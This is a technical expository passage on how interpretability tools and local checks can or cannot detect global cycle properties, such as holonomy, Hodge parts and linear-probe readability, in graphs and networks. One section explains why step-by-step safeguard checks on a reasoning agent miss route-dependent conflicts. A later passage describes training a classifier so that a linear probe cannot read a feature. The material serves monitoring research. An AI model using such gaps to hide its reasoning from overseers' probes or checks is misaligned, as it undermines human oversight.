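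The currency trader's profit becomes a sum in the same way. If the rates are 0.9 euros per dollar, 160 yen per euro and 0.007 dollars per yen, their product is 1.008, a profit of 0.8%. The logarithms of the three rates are about −0.105, 5.075 and −4.962, which add up to 0.008. A linear readout of the *logarithms* therefore detects the profit.

A linear readout of the edge signs can't determine their product around a cycle. If we write a positive edge as 0 and a negative edge as 1, a linear readout can count the negative edges. But the product is +1 for a count of 0, −1 for 1, +1 for 2 and −1 for 3, because each pair of negative edges cancels, and a single threshold can't separate classes that alternate like this. Rotations in a plane have a similar problem because the total wraps around at 360°, which is the same as no rotation, although a sum is enough if the angles are too small to wrap.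 In three dimensions, the order of the rotations also matters. A quarter turn about a vertical axis followed by a quarter turn about a horizontal one gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order, so the angles alone don't determine the holonomy.

The table compares the two triangles, with all eight sign patterns equally common.

| What the tool reads | Product of three signs | Sum of three height differences |
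|---|---|---|
| One edge | 50% correct | Cannot determine the total |
| Every edge, with separate scores added up | At most 75% correct | Exact |
| Every edge, with any function of all three | 100% correct | Exact |

A tool that reads only one edge fails for both triangles, because the result could still be anything, depending on the other two edges. Adding a separate score for each edge fails only for the triangle of signs, where the result isn't a sum of the edges' contributions. A tool that can apply any function to all three edges together has neither limit.

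A strictly edge-local tool can do less than the method in the middle row of the table, because even adding the height differences combines edges around the loop. The 75% limit applies to a linear probe only if it reads the three raw signs rather than a product that an earlier layer has already computed. Whether trained networks compute such products has to be tested by experiment.

### Checking an agent's reasoning step by step

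*Local verification cannot detect non-transportability* (Mishra, 2026) proves a related result about AI agents that carry conclusions from one context to another. Suppose an agent knows how well a drug works for patients with mild kidney disease in hospital, and has to estimate how well it works for patients with severe disease at home. It may have no direct comparison, so it adds up the differences along a series of intermediate contexts. At each step, safeguards for such agents typically check whether the data fit the question, whether two neighbouring contexts are comparable, and perhaps whether three contexts agree with one another.

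Mishra represents the contexts as nodes. An edge joins two contexts if some population belongs to both, which allows them to be compared. Each edge has a real number $\omega$, the measured difference between its two contexts. If one population belongs to all three contexts in a triangle, the triangle counts as filled, and a check can compare all three at once. The agent's estimate for the target is its starting value plus the sum of the differences along its route. All routes give the same estimate exactly when each context can be assigned one value so that every $\omega$ is the difference between the values at the two ends of its edge.

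The agent can reach conflicting conclusions in a ring of four contexts, P, Q, R and S, where neighbours overlap but no three contexts share a common part. At each step around the ring, the agent compares two neighbours and finds that the next context's value is 1 higher. It therefore concludes that R is 2 higher than P if it goes through Q, but 2 lower if it goes through S. The two answers differ by 4, which is the sum of the four steps around the ring.

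A check at Q covers the comparisons from P to Q and from Q to R. The values 0, 1 and 2 fit both, so the check passes. The checks at every other context also pass, even though no four values fit the whole ring.

For the general case, Mishra uses a standard piece of mathematics, the Hodge decomposition, to split the differences into three parts:

$$\omega = g + c + h.$$

- The part $g$ consists of differences between values at the nodes, so it adds up to zero around every cycle. An instrument that reads too high in one context produces an error of this sort, and recalibration removes it.
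- The part $c$ is conflict that a check of a filled triangle can detect.
- The part $h$ adds up to zero around every filled triangle, but not around some cycle that the filled triangles don't cover. In the ring of four, all of $\omega$ belongs to $h$.

The theorem covers any check that depends only on the comparisons around one context, one pair or one filled triangle, and that returns zero whenever those comparisons are consistent with each other. The region around any one of these places has no hole, so some set of values always fits $h$ there, and the check returns zero. Mishra concludes that no collection of such checks can distinguish $\omega$ from $\omega + h$. The definition fully supports this conclusion only when $\omega$ already passes every check. If $\omega$ contains a triangle conflict, adding $h$ could change the result of a check that returns a nonzero number. The narrower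 claim is still the important one for safety, because it covers an agent that passes every check but gives an answer that depends on its route.

When the differences are real numbers, a linear readout could easily reveal the conflict by adding up the four comparisons in the ring. The checks in the theorem miss it because none of them covers a whole ring. They are still more powerful than edge-local tools, since they may combine the three edges of a filled triangle. Mishra also notes that a check on the *size* of the differences could react to $h$, but it would flag large genuine effects just as readily.

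Local checks are enough when filled triangles cover every cycle. Mishra counts 16 independent cycles in an invented market with 15 currencies and 30 quoted pairs. If a trader could check every triangle of quotes, those checks would cover every cycle. But in the example, the quotes in some triangles are not available at the same time, which leaves five independent cycles that no triangle check covers. Every cycle among the ten major currencies is covered, so the usual practice of monitoring triangles misses nothing there.

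**Missing comparisons can make such gaps harder to notice.** Mishra simulated a set of 25 contexts with 21 independent cycles that no filled triangles covered, then deleted overlaps at random. The average number of uncovered cycles still visible fell to 18.3 with 10% of the overlaps missing, 12.0 with 30% and 8.9 with 40%. Deleting an overlap breaks the cycles that pass through it. It can also remove triangles that cover other cycles, but in these simulations that happened more slowly. A sparse set of comparisons can therefore look more coherent than a complete one. A conflict could go undetected in an uncovered cycle, but some of these cycles may contain no conflict.

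A count from incomplete data can in principle be too high, although Mishra states that it is always a lower bound. Suppose four contexts have five overlaps, which form a square with one diagonal, and both triangles are filled, so no cycle is uncovered. If the diagonal is missing from the data, both triangles disappear with it, and the square becomes an uncovered cycle that the complete data did not have. The simulations show a strong tendency toward undercounting, but only in one kind of arrangement.

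Such conflicts can arise without any faulty measurement. Suppose a treatment has an effect of 1 on young patients in hospital B, and no effect on older patients there or on anyone in hospitals A and C. The patients shared by A and B are all young, so that comparison gives +1. The patients shared by B and C are all older, so that comparison gives 0, and the comparison between C and A also gives 0. The total around the triangle is 1, although every comparison is correct for the patients it covers. Comparing young and older patients separately removes the conflict. Mishra therefore proposes dividing the contexts more finely, since more data of the same sort would only confirm the three numbers.

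The simulations give modest support to the idea that $h$ matters in practice. In an earlier version, Mishra inserted $h$ by hand, and it alone predicted the errors that remained after the best available estimate. When the conflicts instead arose from mixed populations, as in the hospital example, the correlation with error was 0.37 for $h$ and 0.33 for $c$. After allowing for the other two parts, the correlation for $h$ was 0.19. Mishra used no real data, and acknowledges that the mechanism behind the conflicts is still part of a model he wrote.

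The theorem is about the contexts that an agent reasons about, not the weights or activations of a neural network. It applies to real-valued comparisons, so it does not cover the signed triangle. Mishra notes that claims about categories would need different mathematics. To apply the theorem to interpretability, a researcher would have to specify which parts of a network are the nodes, which measured differences belong on the edges, and which groups of three the existing tools already compare.

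## What must a tool read to detect a property of a cycle?

A tool can find a cycle's holonomy (the combined transport around it) by reading the transport along each edge and combining them in order. Doing this for every cycle is often impractical, because a graph can have far more cycles than edges. A graph of ten nodes that all connect to one another has 45 edges and 556,014 cycles, but the holonomies of 36 of those cycles determine all the others.

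### Counting independent cycles

Start with five nodes, A to E, and no edges. The graph has five pieces and no cycles. If we add an edge between two separate pieces, it joins them, and the number of pieces falls by one. If we add an edge between two nodes that are already connected, it closes a cycle, and the number of independent cycles rises by one. Every edge does exactly one of these things, so

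$$\text{independent cycles} = \text{edges} - \text{nodes} + \text{pieces}.$$

Now we connect A to each of the other four nodes, then add edges from B to C, C to D and D to E. The first four edges join all the nodes into one piece, and each of the other three closes a triangle with A. The formula gives 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 independent cycles, which we can take to be the triangles ABC, ACD and ADE.

The graph also contains the cycles ABCD, ACDE and ABCDE, but these are consistent whenever the three triangles are. If we go around ABC and then around ACD, we travel from C to A and straight back to C. Those two steps cancel, which leaves a trip around ABCD. A single consistent larger cycle doesn't guarantee that its triangles are consistent, because errors in ABC and ACD can cancel in ABCD.

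### The spanning-tree procedure

To find the coordinates that make the transport on every edge of a spanning tree the identity, pick one node as the root and leave its coordinates alone, so $U_{\text{root}} = I$. Then work outwards. If node $v$ hangs from node $p$ in the tree, set

$$U_v = U_p\, T_{pv},$$

where $T_{pv}$ is the transport from $v$ back to $p$. In effect, $U_v$ carries a description at $v$ back along the tree to the root. The transport on the tree edge from $p$ to $v$ becomes

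$$T'_{vp} = U_v\, T_{vp}\, U_p^{-1} = U_p\, T_{pv}\, T_{vp}\, U_p^{-1} = I,$$

because crossing an edge and coming straight back changes nothing.

For an edge from $u$ to $v$ outside the tree, the new transport is $U_v\, T_{vu}\, U_u^{-1}$. Read from right to left, the product goes from the root to $u$ along the tree, crosses the edge to $v$, and returns to the root along the tree. It is the holonomy, in the root's coordinates, of the one cycle that the edge forms with the tree.

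Suppose the transports in the five-node graph are rotations in a plane, so combining them means adding angles. We take A as the root and its four edges as the tree.

| Edge | Original transport | After the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 20° | 0° |
| A to C | 60° | 0° |
| A to D | 90° | 0° |
| A to E | 120° | 0° |
| B to C | 30° | −10° |
| C to D | 40° | 10° |
| D to E | 30° | 0° |

The −10° is the total around triangle ABC: 20° from A to B, 30° from B to C, and −60° from C back to A. Triangle ACD is off by 10°, and ADE is consistent.

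A different tree may give different cycles, but there are always three. In *Categorical Belief Propagation*, ter Horst, Mahadevan and Zambrano (2026) apply the procedure to graphs whose nodes are local constraints. They choose a tree that keeps the constraints with the largest overlaps connected. Sorting the edges takes most of the time needed to find this tree.

When the transports are estimates, it helps to choose a tree that keeps the cycles short. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* proves that for rotations and reflections, the error in a cycle's holonomy is at most the sum of the errors on its edges. In a plane, 40 edges with errors of 1° each could make a consistent cycle appear to be off by 40°.

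### Finding the faulty edge

The angles in the table are a consistent set with one change, which was to make the transport from A to C 60° instead of 50°. The procedure gives 0° for AC because that edge is in the tree, and the error appears on BC and CD, whose angles were correct. The numbers left over therefore identify which cycles are inconsistent but not which edge caused the inconsistency.

A single cycle isn't enough to identify the edge either. ABC would be off by −10° if the transport from A to B or from B to C were 10° too small, or if the one from A to C were 10° too large.

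*Attention as Lattice Gauge Theory* (Sarkar, Mukherjee and Sato, 2026) explains how two overlapping triangles can identify a wrong edge. Triangles ABC and ACD share the edge AC, and the larger cycle ABCD uses all their other edges. The total around ABCD is 20° + 30° + 40° − 90° = 0°. If exactly one edge is wrong, it must be AC, the only edge that lies on both triangles but not on ABCD.

This doesn't work for every edge. If AB were faulty, the cycles ABC, ABCD and ABCDE would be inconsistent and the other three would not. A fault on BC would give the same pattern, because B has only two edges and any cycle that uses one must use the other. We can distinguish two edges only if some cycle contains one of them and not the other.

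Identifying AC as the fault also depends on our assumption that there is only one. The same totals would arise if AC were correct, the transport from B to C were 10° too small and the one from C to D were 10° too large. Turning the coordinates at C by 10° converts one explanation into the other, so no measurement of any cycle can distinguish them. We attribute the error to AC because one fault is simpler than two, which is reasonable if faults are rare and unrelated.

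Sarkar et al. tested this kind of reasoning on artificial data. They gave 14 entities hidden orderings of four objects, so that the relation between any two entities was one of 24 permutations. They revealed the relations for some pairs, made a fraction of those wrong, and inferred the relations for the other pairs. Their method, which needs no training, considers every two-step path between a pair and gives more weight to paths that agree with one another. If the unknown edge is AC, the paths through B and D form the four-edge loop ABCD, which does not include AC.

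The table gives their results when entities had known relations with eight others on average and about 30% of those relations were wrong.

| Method | Unknown relations inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| One path | 48.8% |
| All two-step paths, equal weights | 91.2% |
| Paths weighted by loops that avoid the edge | 93.7% |
| Paths weighted by triangles that include the edge | 82.0% |

Most of the improvement came from using many paths rather than from the weights. The last row is worse because a triangle that includes a guessed edge partly confirms the guess. An established eigenvector method scored 93.3%, about the same as the best row. The experiment therefore supports the rule about avoiding the edge more than the new method.

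The order of the transports also matters. In a related test, Sarkar and colleagues tried to detect triangles that contained a wrong relation, measuring success on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full holonomy scored 0.99 and missed only the 1.4% of corrupted triangles in which two or more errors cancelled. A measure that ignored the order of the permutations scored only 0.76. Such a measure depends only on whether each permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and 11 of the 23 wrong permutations that could replace a correct one match it in this respect.

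A tool that examines several cycles should also keep more than one number for each. For a single cycle, the eigenvalues of the holonomy contain all the information that doesn't depend on coordinates, such as the angle of a rotation. But two cycles in three dimensions could each rotate a vector by 90° about the same axis or about different axes. If the tool saved only the angles, it couldn't distinguish these cases.

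### Splitting edge values into three parts

When the edge values are real numbers, such as height differences, the Hodge decomposition gives more detail. It splits them into three parts, usually called *gradient*, *curl* and *harmonic*, which Mishra wrote as $g$, $c$ and $h$.

We can calculate them with two least-squares fits. To find the gradient part, choose a value $\varphi$ for each node so as to minimise

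$$\sum_{u \to v} \bigl(\omega_{uv} - (\varphi_v - \varphi_u)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\omega_{uv}$ is the measured value on the edge from $u$ to $v$. The fitted differences $\varphi_v - \varphi_u$ are the gradient part. To find the curl part, give each filled triangle a number, add that number to each of its edges in the direction of travel around the triangle, and choose the numbers that fit $\omega$ best. Whatever neither fit explains is the harmonic part.

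Fitting one part doesn't change the fit of another. The differences between node values add up to zero around any triangle, so the gradient part is at right angles to every triangle's circulation. The squared sizes of the three parts therefore add up to the squared size of the whole.

Kasubuchi and Fukiya (2026), in *HodgePhaseNet*, give an example small enough to do by hand. Two triangles meet at node 1, and only one of them is filled. The values around the filled triangle are 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, which add up to 1.5. The values around the unfilled triangle are −0.75, 2.25 and −0.75, which add up to 0.75. Since the triangles share no edges, we can spread each total evenly over its three edges:

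| | Filled triangle | Unfilled triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Measured values | 1.5, 1.5, −1.5 | −0.75, 2.25, −0.75 |
| Gradient | 1, 1, −2 | −1, 2, −1 |
| Curl | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Harmonic | 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A tool that checked only the filled triangle would find the conflict of 1.5 and miss the conflict of 0.75. The decomposition also doesn't locate faults, because the harmonic part would be 0.25 on each edge even if one edge had caused the whole 0.75.

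El-Yaagoubi, Chung and Ombao (2026), in *Topological Effective Connectivity Modeling in Brain Networks*, tested the calculation on a larger graph with a hole in it. They arranged 16 nodes in a 4 by 4 grid, joined horizontal, vertical and diagonal neighbours, and filled the triangles in every small square except the central one. They then built a set of edge values from three known ingredients:

- a high value at one corner and a low value at the opposite corner, which gave a gradient part of size 3.674
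- two distant triangles circulating in opposite directions, which gave a curl part of size 2.449
- a circulation around the hole, which gave a harmonic part of size 3.500.

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared edge values. The decomposition recovered all three parts, and their sizes combine as expected:

$$\sqrt{3.674^2 + 2.449^2 + 3.500^2} \approx 5.635.$$

The harmonic part makes up about 39% of the squared total, and checking filled triangles would detect none of it. The test confirms that the calculation works when the answer is known, but it isn't evidence that harmonic parts of this size occur in real systems.

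The paper describes the circulation around the hole as having one degree of freedom. This is right only if the two diagonals of the central square are removed along with its triangles. The graph then has 40 edges and 40 − 16 + 1 = 25 independent cycles, and the filled triangles cover 24 of them. If the diagonals stayed, three cycles would be uncovered.

The division between the curl and harmonic parts depends on which triangles the researcher fills. When El-Yaagoubi and colleagues applied the method to recordings from rats' brains, they filled every triangle in the grid of electrodes, which made the harmonic part zero regardless of the brain activity.

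**If we calculate each edge value by subtracting one node's reading from another's, the values add up to zero around every cycle, whatever the network does.** Kasubuchi and Fukiya prove that such values have no curl or harmonic part. For example, if a researcher trains a linear probe at every node and uses the differences between the probes' readings as the edge values, the readings will fit every edge perfectly and the decomposition can never find a conflict. To find one, a tool needs a separate measurement of how each pair of neighbours is related.

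### Does repeating local checks help?

Running the same check again on the same edge gives the same result. But a tool could pass its results from neighbour to neighbour, so that after enough rounds each node has received information from the whole graph. Graph neural networks do this by *message passing*. In each round, every node $i$ updates its state $h_i$ using the sum of the messages from its neighbours $N(i)$:

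$$h_i^{(t+1)} = U_t\Bigl(h_i^{(t)},\ \sum_{j \in N(i)} M_t\bigl(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

All the nodes use the same learned functions $U_t$ and $M_t$.

A ring of six nodes has the same number of nodes and edges as two separate triangles, and every node in both graphs has two neighbours. If all the nodes start in the same state, then in every round each one receives the same two messages as the others and moves to the same new state. The nodes of the two graphs therefore never differ, and no calculation from their final states can tell the graphs apart. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I²-GNNs*, use the same argument for two cycles of any length *L* and a single cycle of length 2*L*.

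We can get both of these graphs from the signed triangle by replacing each node with two copies, one for +1 and one for −1. A positive edge joins copies with the same sign, and a negative edge joins copies with opposite signs. Suppose we start at the +1 copy of A and go around once. If the product of the signs is +1, we return to the start after three steps, so the six copies form two triangles. If the product is −1, we arrive at the −1 copy of A and need another lap to get back, so the six copies form one ring. Swapping the code at a node only swaps its two copies, so this six-node graph keeps exactly the information that doesn't depend on the codes. Standard message passing on it can't determine the product, however many rounds it runs.

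The problem extends beyond rings. In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) prove that standard message passing can't count occurrences of any connected pattern with three or more nodes if an occurrence must have no extra edges among its nodes. If extra edges are allowed, it can count stars (one node joined to several others), because each node receives a message from each of its neighbours.

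More powerful methods keep a state for each group of nodes. Chen and colleagues show that a method with a state for every ordered group of *k* nodes can count any pattern of up to *k* nodes, even before it passes a message. But a graph of 100 nodes has 100⁶, or a trillion, ordered groups of six nodes.

A simpler solution is to mark one node so that its messages are recognisable when they return. In a triangle, a message can leave the marked node and come back after exactly three steps. In a ring of six, every route back to the start takes an even number of steps, so one mark is enough to tell the two graphs apart.

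Counting cycles through a node is harder, since a message can also return along the path it took out. Huang and colleagues prove that a network that marks one node at a time can count cycles of length three and four through that node, but not longer ones. They note that an earlier paper claimed this method worked for every length because its proof confused cycles with routes that revisit nodes. If the network also marks one neighbour at a time, it can count cycles of up to six nodes, but this multiplies the computation by the number of neighbours per node.

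*Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power* (2023) describes a network that keeps a state for each pair of nodes at most two steps apart. Each update combines three pairs that close a loop, and the lengths of the pairs limit the cycles that the network can count. Three pairs at distance two form a loop of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 steps, and when the experimenters removed these updates, the network could no longer count six-cycles. When they also removed the 2 + 2 + 1 updates, it could no longer count five-cycles. When they removed the 2 + 1 + 1 updates as well, it could no longer count four-cycles but could still count triangles.

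These limits apply to methods that treat all nodes alike. Someone studying a transformer can name every component and can carry out the spanning-tree procedure using only local steps, starting at the root and passing coordinates outwards.

Some repeated local updates can be unreliable even when a tool can name the nodes. Belief propagation is a widely used algorithm in which the parts of a probability model repeatedly exchange estimates. It gives exact answers when the graph is a tree, but ter Horst and colleagues describe how it may oscillate forever or settle on a wrong answer when the graph has cycles. They instead compute a holonomy for each edge outside a spanning tree, then add variables to the model to track any nontrivial holonomies. They don't claim that this is fast for every graph.

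### When checking each edge is enough

Finding a global frame means combining information from the whole graph, but checking one doesn't. Suppose someone proposes a matrix $F_v$ for every node $v$ and claims that together they form a global frame. For each edge from $u$ to $v$, we only have to check whether

$$T_{vu} = F_v\, F_u^{-1}.$$

If every edge passes, every cycle is consistent. For a triangle, the holonomy is

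$$T_{AC}\, T_{CB}\, T_{BA} = F_A F_C^{-1}\; F_C F_B^{-1}\; F_B F_A^{-1} = I,$$

since each matrix meets its own inverse. The same cancellation works for a cycle of any length, including cycles that nobody has examined. In the other direction, if some cycle is inconsistent, then at least one of its edges fails, whatever frame anyone proposes.

In the five-node graph, someone might propose angles of 0°, 20°, 50°, 90° and 120° for A to E. The differences between these angles match the transports on six of the seven edges, but the transport from A to C is 60° and their angles differ by 50°. Changing C's angle to 60° fixes that edge but creates mismatches on BC and CD. No choice of angles matches all seven edges.

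This is compatible with the earlier result that separate edge checks can miss an inconsistent cycle, because each of those checks read only the transport on its own edge. The checks here also read the proposed frame at both ends of the edge, and those frames already contain information from the rest of the graph.

The checks have to be strict. If we accept any edge that matches to within 1°, a cycle of 100 edges can pass every check and still be off by a total of 100°.

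Computer scientists study the same idea for networks of computers in which each machine can communicate only with its neighbours. A prover who knows the whole network gives each node a label, and each node compares its label with those of its neighbours. If the network has the property, some set of labels makes every node accept. If it doesn't, at least one node rejects whatever the labels are, so the nodes don't have to trust the prover. Korman, Kutten and Peleg developed this approach in *Proof Labeling Schemes* (2005), and Göös and Suomela studied how long the labels need to be in *Locally Checkable Proofs* (2011).

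A standard example certifies that a chosen set of edges forms a spanning tree of a connected network. The prover gives each node three pieces of information: the name of the root, the node's distance from the root along the tree, and which neighbour is its parent. Each node then checks that

- its neighbours all have the same root name
- its parent's distance is exactly one less than its own, or, if its distance is zero, that it is the root
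- the chosen edges at the node are exactly the ones that lead to its parent and its children.

Suppose the prover claims that a ring of four nodes is part of a tree and names the next node around the ring as each node's parent. The distance labels would have to fall by one at every step and still return to their starting value, so at least one node would reject. This works only if the labels are ordinary whole numbers. If they wrapped around from 0 to 3, the ring could use 3, 2, 1, 0 and pass.

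Such labels are short. In a network of 1,000 nodes, a distance takes at most 10 bits. For a signed graph, one bit per node, specifying which of Harary's two groups the node belongs to, is enough to certify that every cycle has product +1. Certifying that some cycle has product −1 takes longer labels, because they have to direct each node to that cycle, which may be far from most nodes.

### Costs and assumptions

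The methods differ in what they cost and in what the researcher has to know beforehand.

| Method | Main cost | What the researcher must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Spanning tree | One matrix product for each node except the root, and two for each edge outside the tree | An invertible transport for every edge |
| Overlapping loops | One extra loop for each pair of triangles that share an edge | The transports, and a reason to expect few faults |
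| Hodge decomposition | Two least-squares fits, with each step taking time proportional to the number of edges and filled triangles | A real number for every edge, and a list of the filled triangles |
| Message passing with two marks | One run for each node and neighbour, within the area around the node | Nodes that can carry marks, and cycles of at most six nodes |
| Checking a proposed frame | One matrix product and one comparison for each edge | The transports, and someone to propose the frame |

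The computation is manageable for a graph of moderate size. With the 90 context clusters and 173 edges described earlier, the spanning-tree procedure takes at most 257 matrix products. Getting the transports is harder, because researchers have to estimate each one from activations that belong to both of its nodes, and the estimate is unreliable in directions where those activations hardly vary. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* bounds the resulting error in the rotation, and the bound doubles each time the estimated transport's smallest stretching factor halves. If a proposed frame passes on every edge, the estimated transports are consistent with each other, but they may still be wrong.

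## When can a linear probe still read a global property?

A linear probe can read a global property if the network has already computed it and stored the result along a direction in the layer the probe reads. In the signed triangle, a linear probe on the three raw signs gets at most 75% of cases right. If an earlier layer multiplies the signs and writes the product into the residual stream, a probe that reads this value gets every case right.

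This is the main reply to the argument that piecewise tools are limited, but it covers only results that the network computes. The network may not compute facts about how it is organised. A probe can also read results that the network never uses.

### The triangle inside a network

Suppose a layer receives the three signs and counts the negative edges, *t*. It can compute two more values with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

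| *t* | ReLU(*t* − 1) | ReLU(*t* − 2) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is

$$p = t - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2),$$

which is 1 exactly when the product of the signs is −1. Since *p* is a weighted sum, a linear probe on these three values can read the product even before the network stores it in a single unit. The ReLU units have already done the nonlinear part.

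A probe can also succeed on a network that wasn't trained to multiply signs. If the layer has enough ReLU units with random weights, the eight triangles produce eight linearly independent activation vectors. A linear probe can then fit any labelling of the triangles, including the product of their signs.

### Control tasks

A control task can distinguish the layer that counts negative edges from the layer with random weights. We give each of the eight triangles a random label and train a second probe to predict it. A probe on the random layer can fit all 256 possible labellings, so its perfect accuracy on the product is no evidence that the layer computes products. The counting layer has the same activations for any two triangles with the same number of negative edges, *t*. A probe on it can fit only the 16 labellings that depend on *t* alone, so it predicts the product perfectly but usually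 fails the control task.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, whose random labels follow a rule that a probe could memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes assigning a random tag to each distinct word and using it wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on this task by memorising words. It could do well on the real task in the same way, by memorising that "walk" is a verb without getting any grammar from the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes on part-of-speech tagging, meaning they had a larger gap between real-task and control-task accuracy, while their real-task accuracy was similar.

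The control has to test for the shortcut that the researcher suspects. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting each state's position. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

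Low selectivity is harder to interpret. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks depend on the assumption that the network's activations can't help predict random labels. But activations usually identify the word, which is enough to look up its random tag.

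### Why networks often store results linearly

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* proposes that linear probes can read a transformer's results because, by design, some of its parts read the residual stream through linear maps. An attention head applies a linear map to the information it copies from one position to another. At the end of the network, another linear map, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

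Suppose that some later step reads a feature through a linear map $W$, by taking a weighted sum $\phi^\top W h(c)$, where $h(c)$ is the activation vector in context $c$. We can rewrite this as

$$\phi^\top W h(c) = w^\top h(c), \qquad w = W^\top \phi.$$

The direction $w$ doesn't depend on the context. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, the activations in both must have the same component along $w$. A linear probe with direction $w$ therefore works in every context.

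For example, suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a triangle is consistent. The difference between the scores of the two answers is

$$(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})^\top h_L,$$

where $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are rows of the unembedding matrix and $h_L$ is the final activation vector, after normalisation. A linear probe with this direction will agree with the model's preference on every input. **Any yes-or-no property that a model can reliably report in its next token is therefore linearly readable at the end of the network, however complicated the computation behind it.**

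The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that a linear map can read the feature, so it can't show that this is true of every feature. The paper identifies attention heads as a likely exception because they use a nonlinear step to select which positions to read. MLPs also apply a nonlinear function to whatever they read.

A linear probe can perform poorly when the network's own readout is nonlinear. In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its final linear map. The MLP got about 95% of the answers right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. Guessing would get about 1%, so the probe did find part of the answer. The MLP readout didn't require the network to arrange the numbers in a circle, but the network did so in some training runs, and in those runs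 the linear probe succeeded too.

The paper also tested whether one direction works across contexts. It used the model's activations for the names of five countries as directions for classifying descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". This classified 83% of the descriptions correctly in Llama 3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing. On six emotions, the same method got 52%, compared with 17% for guessing. These scores come from the attention head that did best on each task, so a typical head would do worse.

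### Reading a state that depends on order

An informal experiment, published as a forum post, tested whether a language model keeps track of a login session. Reading is always allowed, but writing requires a login. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, logging out resets the count of failures, and any broken rule puts the session into a permanent "rule broken" state. The session has six possible states, and the current one never appears in the text. Each event takes the session from one state to the next, so the final state is the combined effect of all the events in order, much as a holonomy is the combined effect of the transports around a cycle.

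The experimenters generated about 4,000 sessions, ran them through Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained a linear probe to predict the state after each event. The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that saw only the text and 20% for always guessing the most common state.

A more demanding test used only the cases where the order of events decides the state. The probe scored 80.8% on these cases, while no method that ignores order can score above 60.4%. The same procedure did much worse on an untrained copy of the network. Layer 4 gave higher accuracy than layer 18, but a control task with random labels showed that probes on early layers had partly memorised the wording of the sessions, so the experimenters reported results from layer 18.

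The probe could hardly distinguish two failed logins from a locked account. When the experimenters restricted the order-dependent cases to these two states, the probe was right 50.8% of the time. Stating the rules in the prompt raised this to only 56%. The probe correctly identified the "two failures" state in 82% of cases immediately after a failed attempt. After five to eight uneventful turns, it did so in only 10%, usually classifying the state as a locked account instead.

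The experimenters concluded that the model doesn't keep a count of failed attempts. To check this, they trained two more probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had stored a wrong count, these probes should have made similar mistakes, but they agreed in only 34% of the cases that the original probe got wrong. This supports the view that the activations contained no stable linear signal for the count. But all the probes were linear, so the count could still be there in a nonlinear form. The model might also count the failed attempts only when it has to act, since they remain in the text.

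A network may also represent one global property more clearly than another. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks trained on sequences of nested brackets. A probe identified the innermost open bracket with nearly 100% accuracy, and when the experimenters changed a bracket's type, the probe's output changed to match. Readings of the nesting depth had a correlation of only 0.40–0.45 with the true depth. Both properties depend on the whole sequence so far. The difference may arise because the network needs the innermost open bracket to predict which closing bracket can come next.

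### When a linear probe fails

Another informal forum post describes a network that stored a property in a form that a linear probe could not read. The network was a small classifier that labelled short texts for eight features, such as whether they mentioned food, a country or a person, and was over 95% accurate on each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, linear probes trained on a hidden layer of 64 units scored at least 0.995 for seven of the features. For mentions of a country, **the linear probe scored 0.487 and a small nonlinear probe scored 0.987**.

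The network had reused the direction for food. Let $z$ be an activation's component along that direction. The sign of $z$ indicated whether the text mentioned food, and its size indicated whether the text mentioned a country, with values near zero meaning that it did. A linear probe on $z$ can only choose a threshold, but the texts without a country lay on both sides of those with one. Using $z^2$ as the score separated them almost as well as the nonlinear probe did, at 0.976. A later layer could recover the same information with two ReLU units, because

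$$|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z).$$

This classifier was a puzzle for people learning interpretability, so it shows that such storage is possible but not that it is common. The author then trained another classifier with a penalty for letting a linear probe detect countries. The linear probe scored 0.519 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.974. The classifier was still at least about 95% accurate on every feature.

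Nonlinear probes only partly solve the problem, because they can do the computation themselves. A small MLP probe on the three raw signs of a triangle could learn to multiply them and score 100%, even if the network had done nothing with them. Its success would show that the activations contain the signs, but not that the network had combined them. Linear probes are useful partly because they can compute much less themselves.

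A failed linear probe therefore has several possible explanations, which call for different tests.

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The network stores the property nonlinearly | Train a nonlinear probe and a matching control |
| The result is in another layer or at another token | Repeat the probe across layers and tokens |
| The information is spread over several tokens | Give one probe the activations from all of them |
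| The network computes the property only on demand | Ask a question that requires it, and probe just before the answer |
| The probe had too little data | See whether accuracy rises with more examples |
| The network never computes the property | Check whether its behaviour ever depends on the property |

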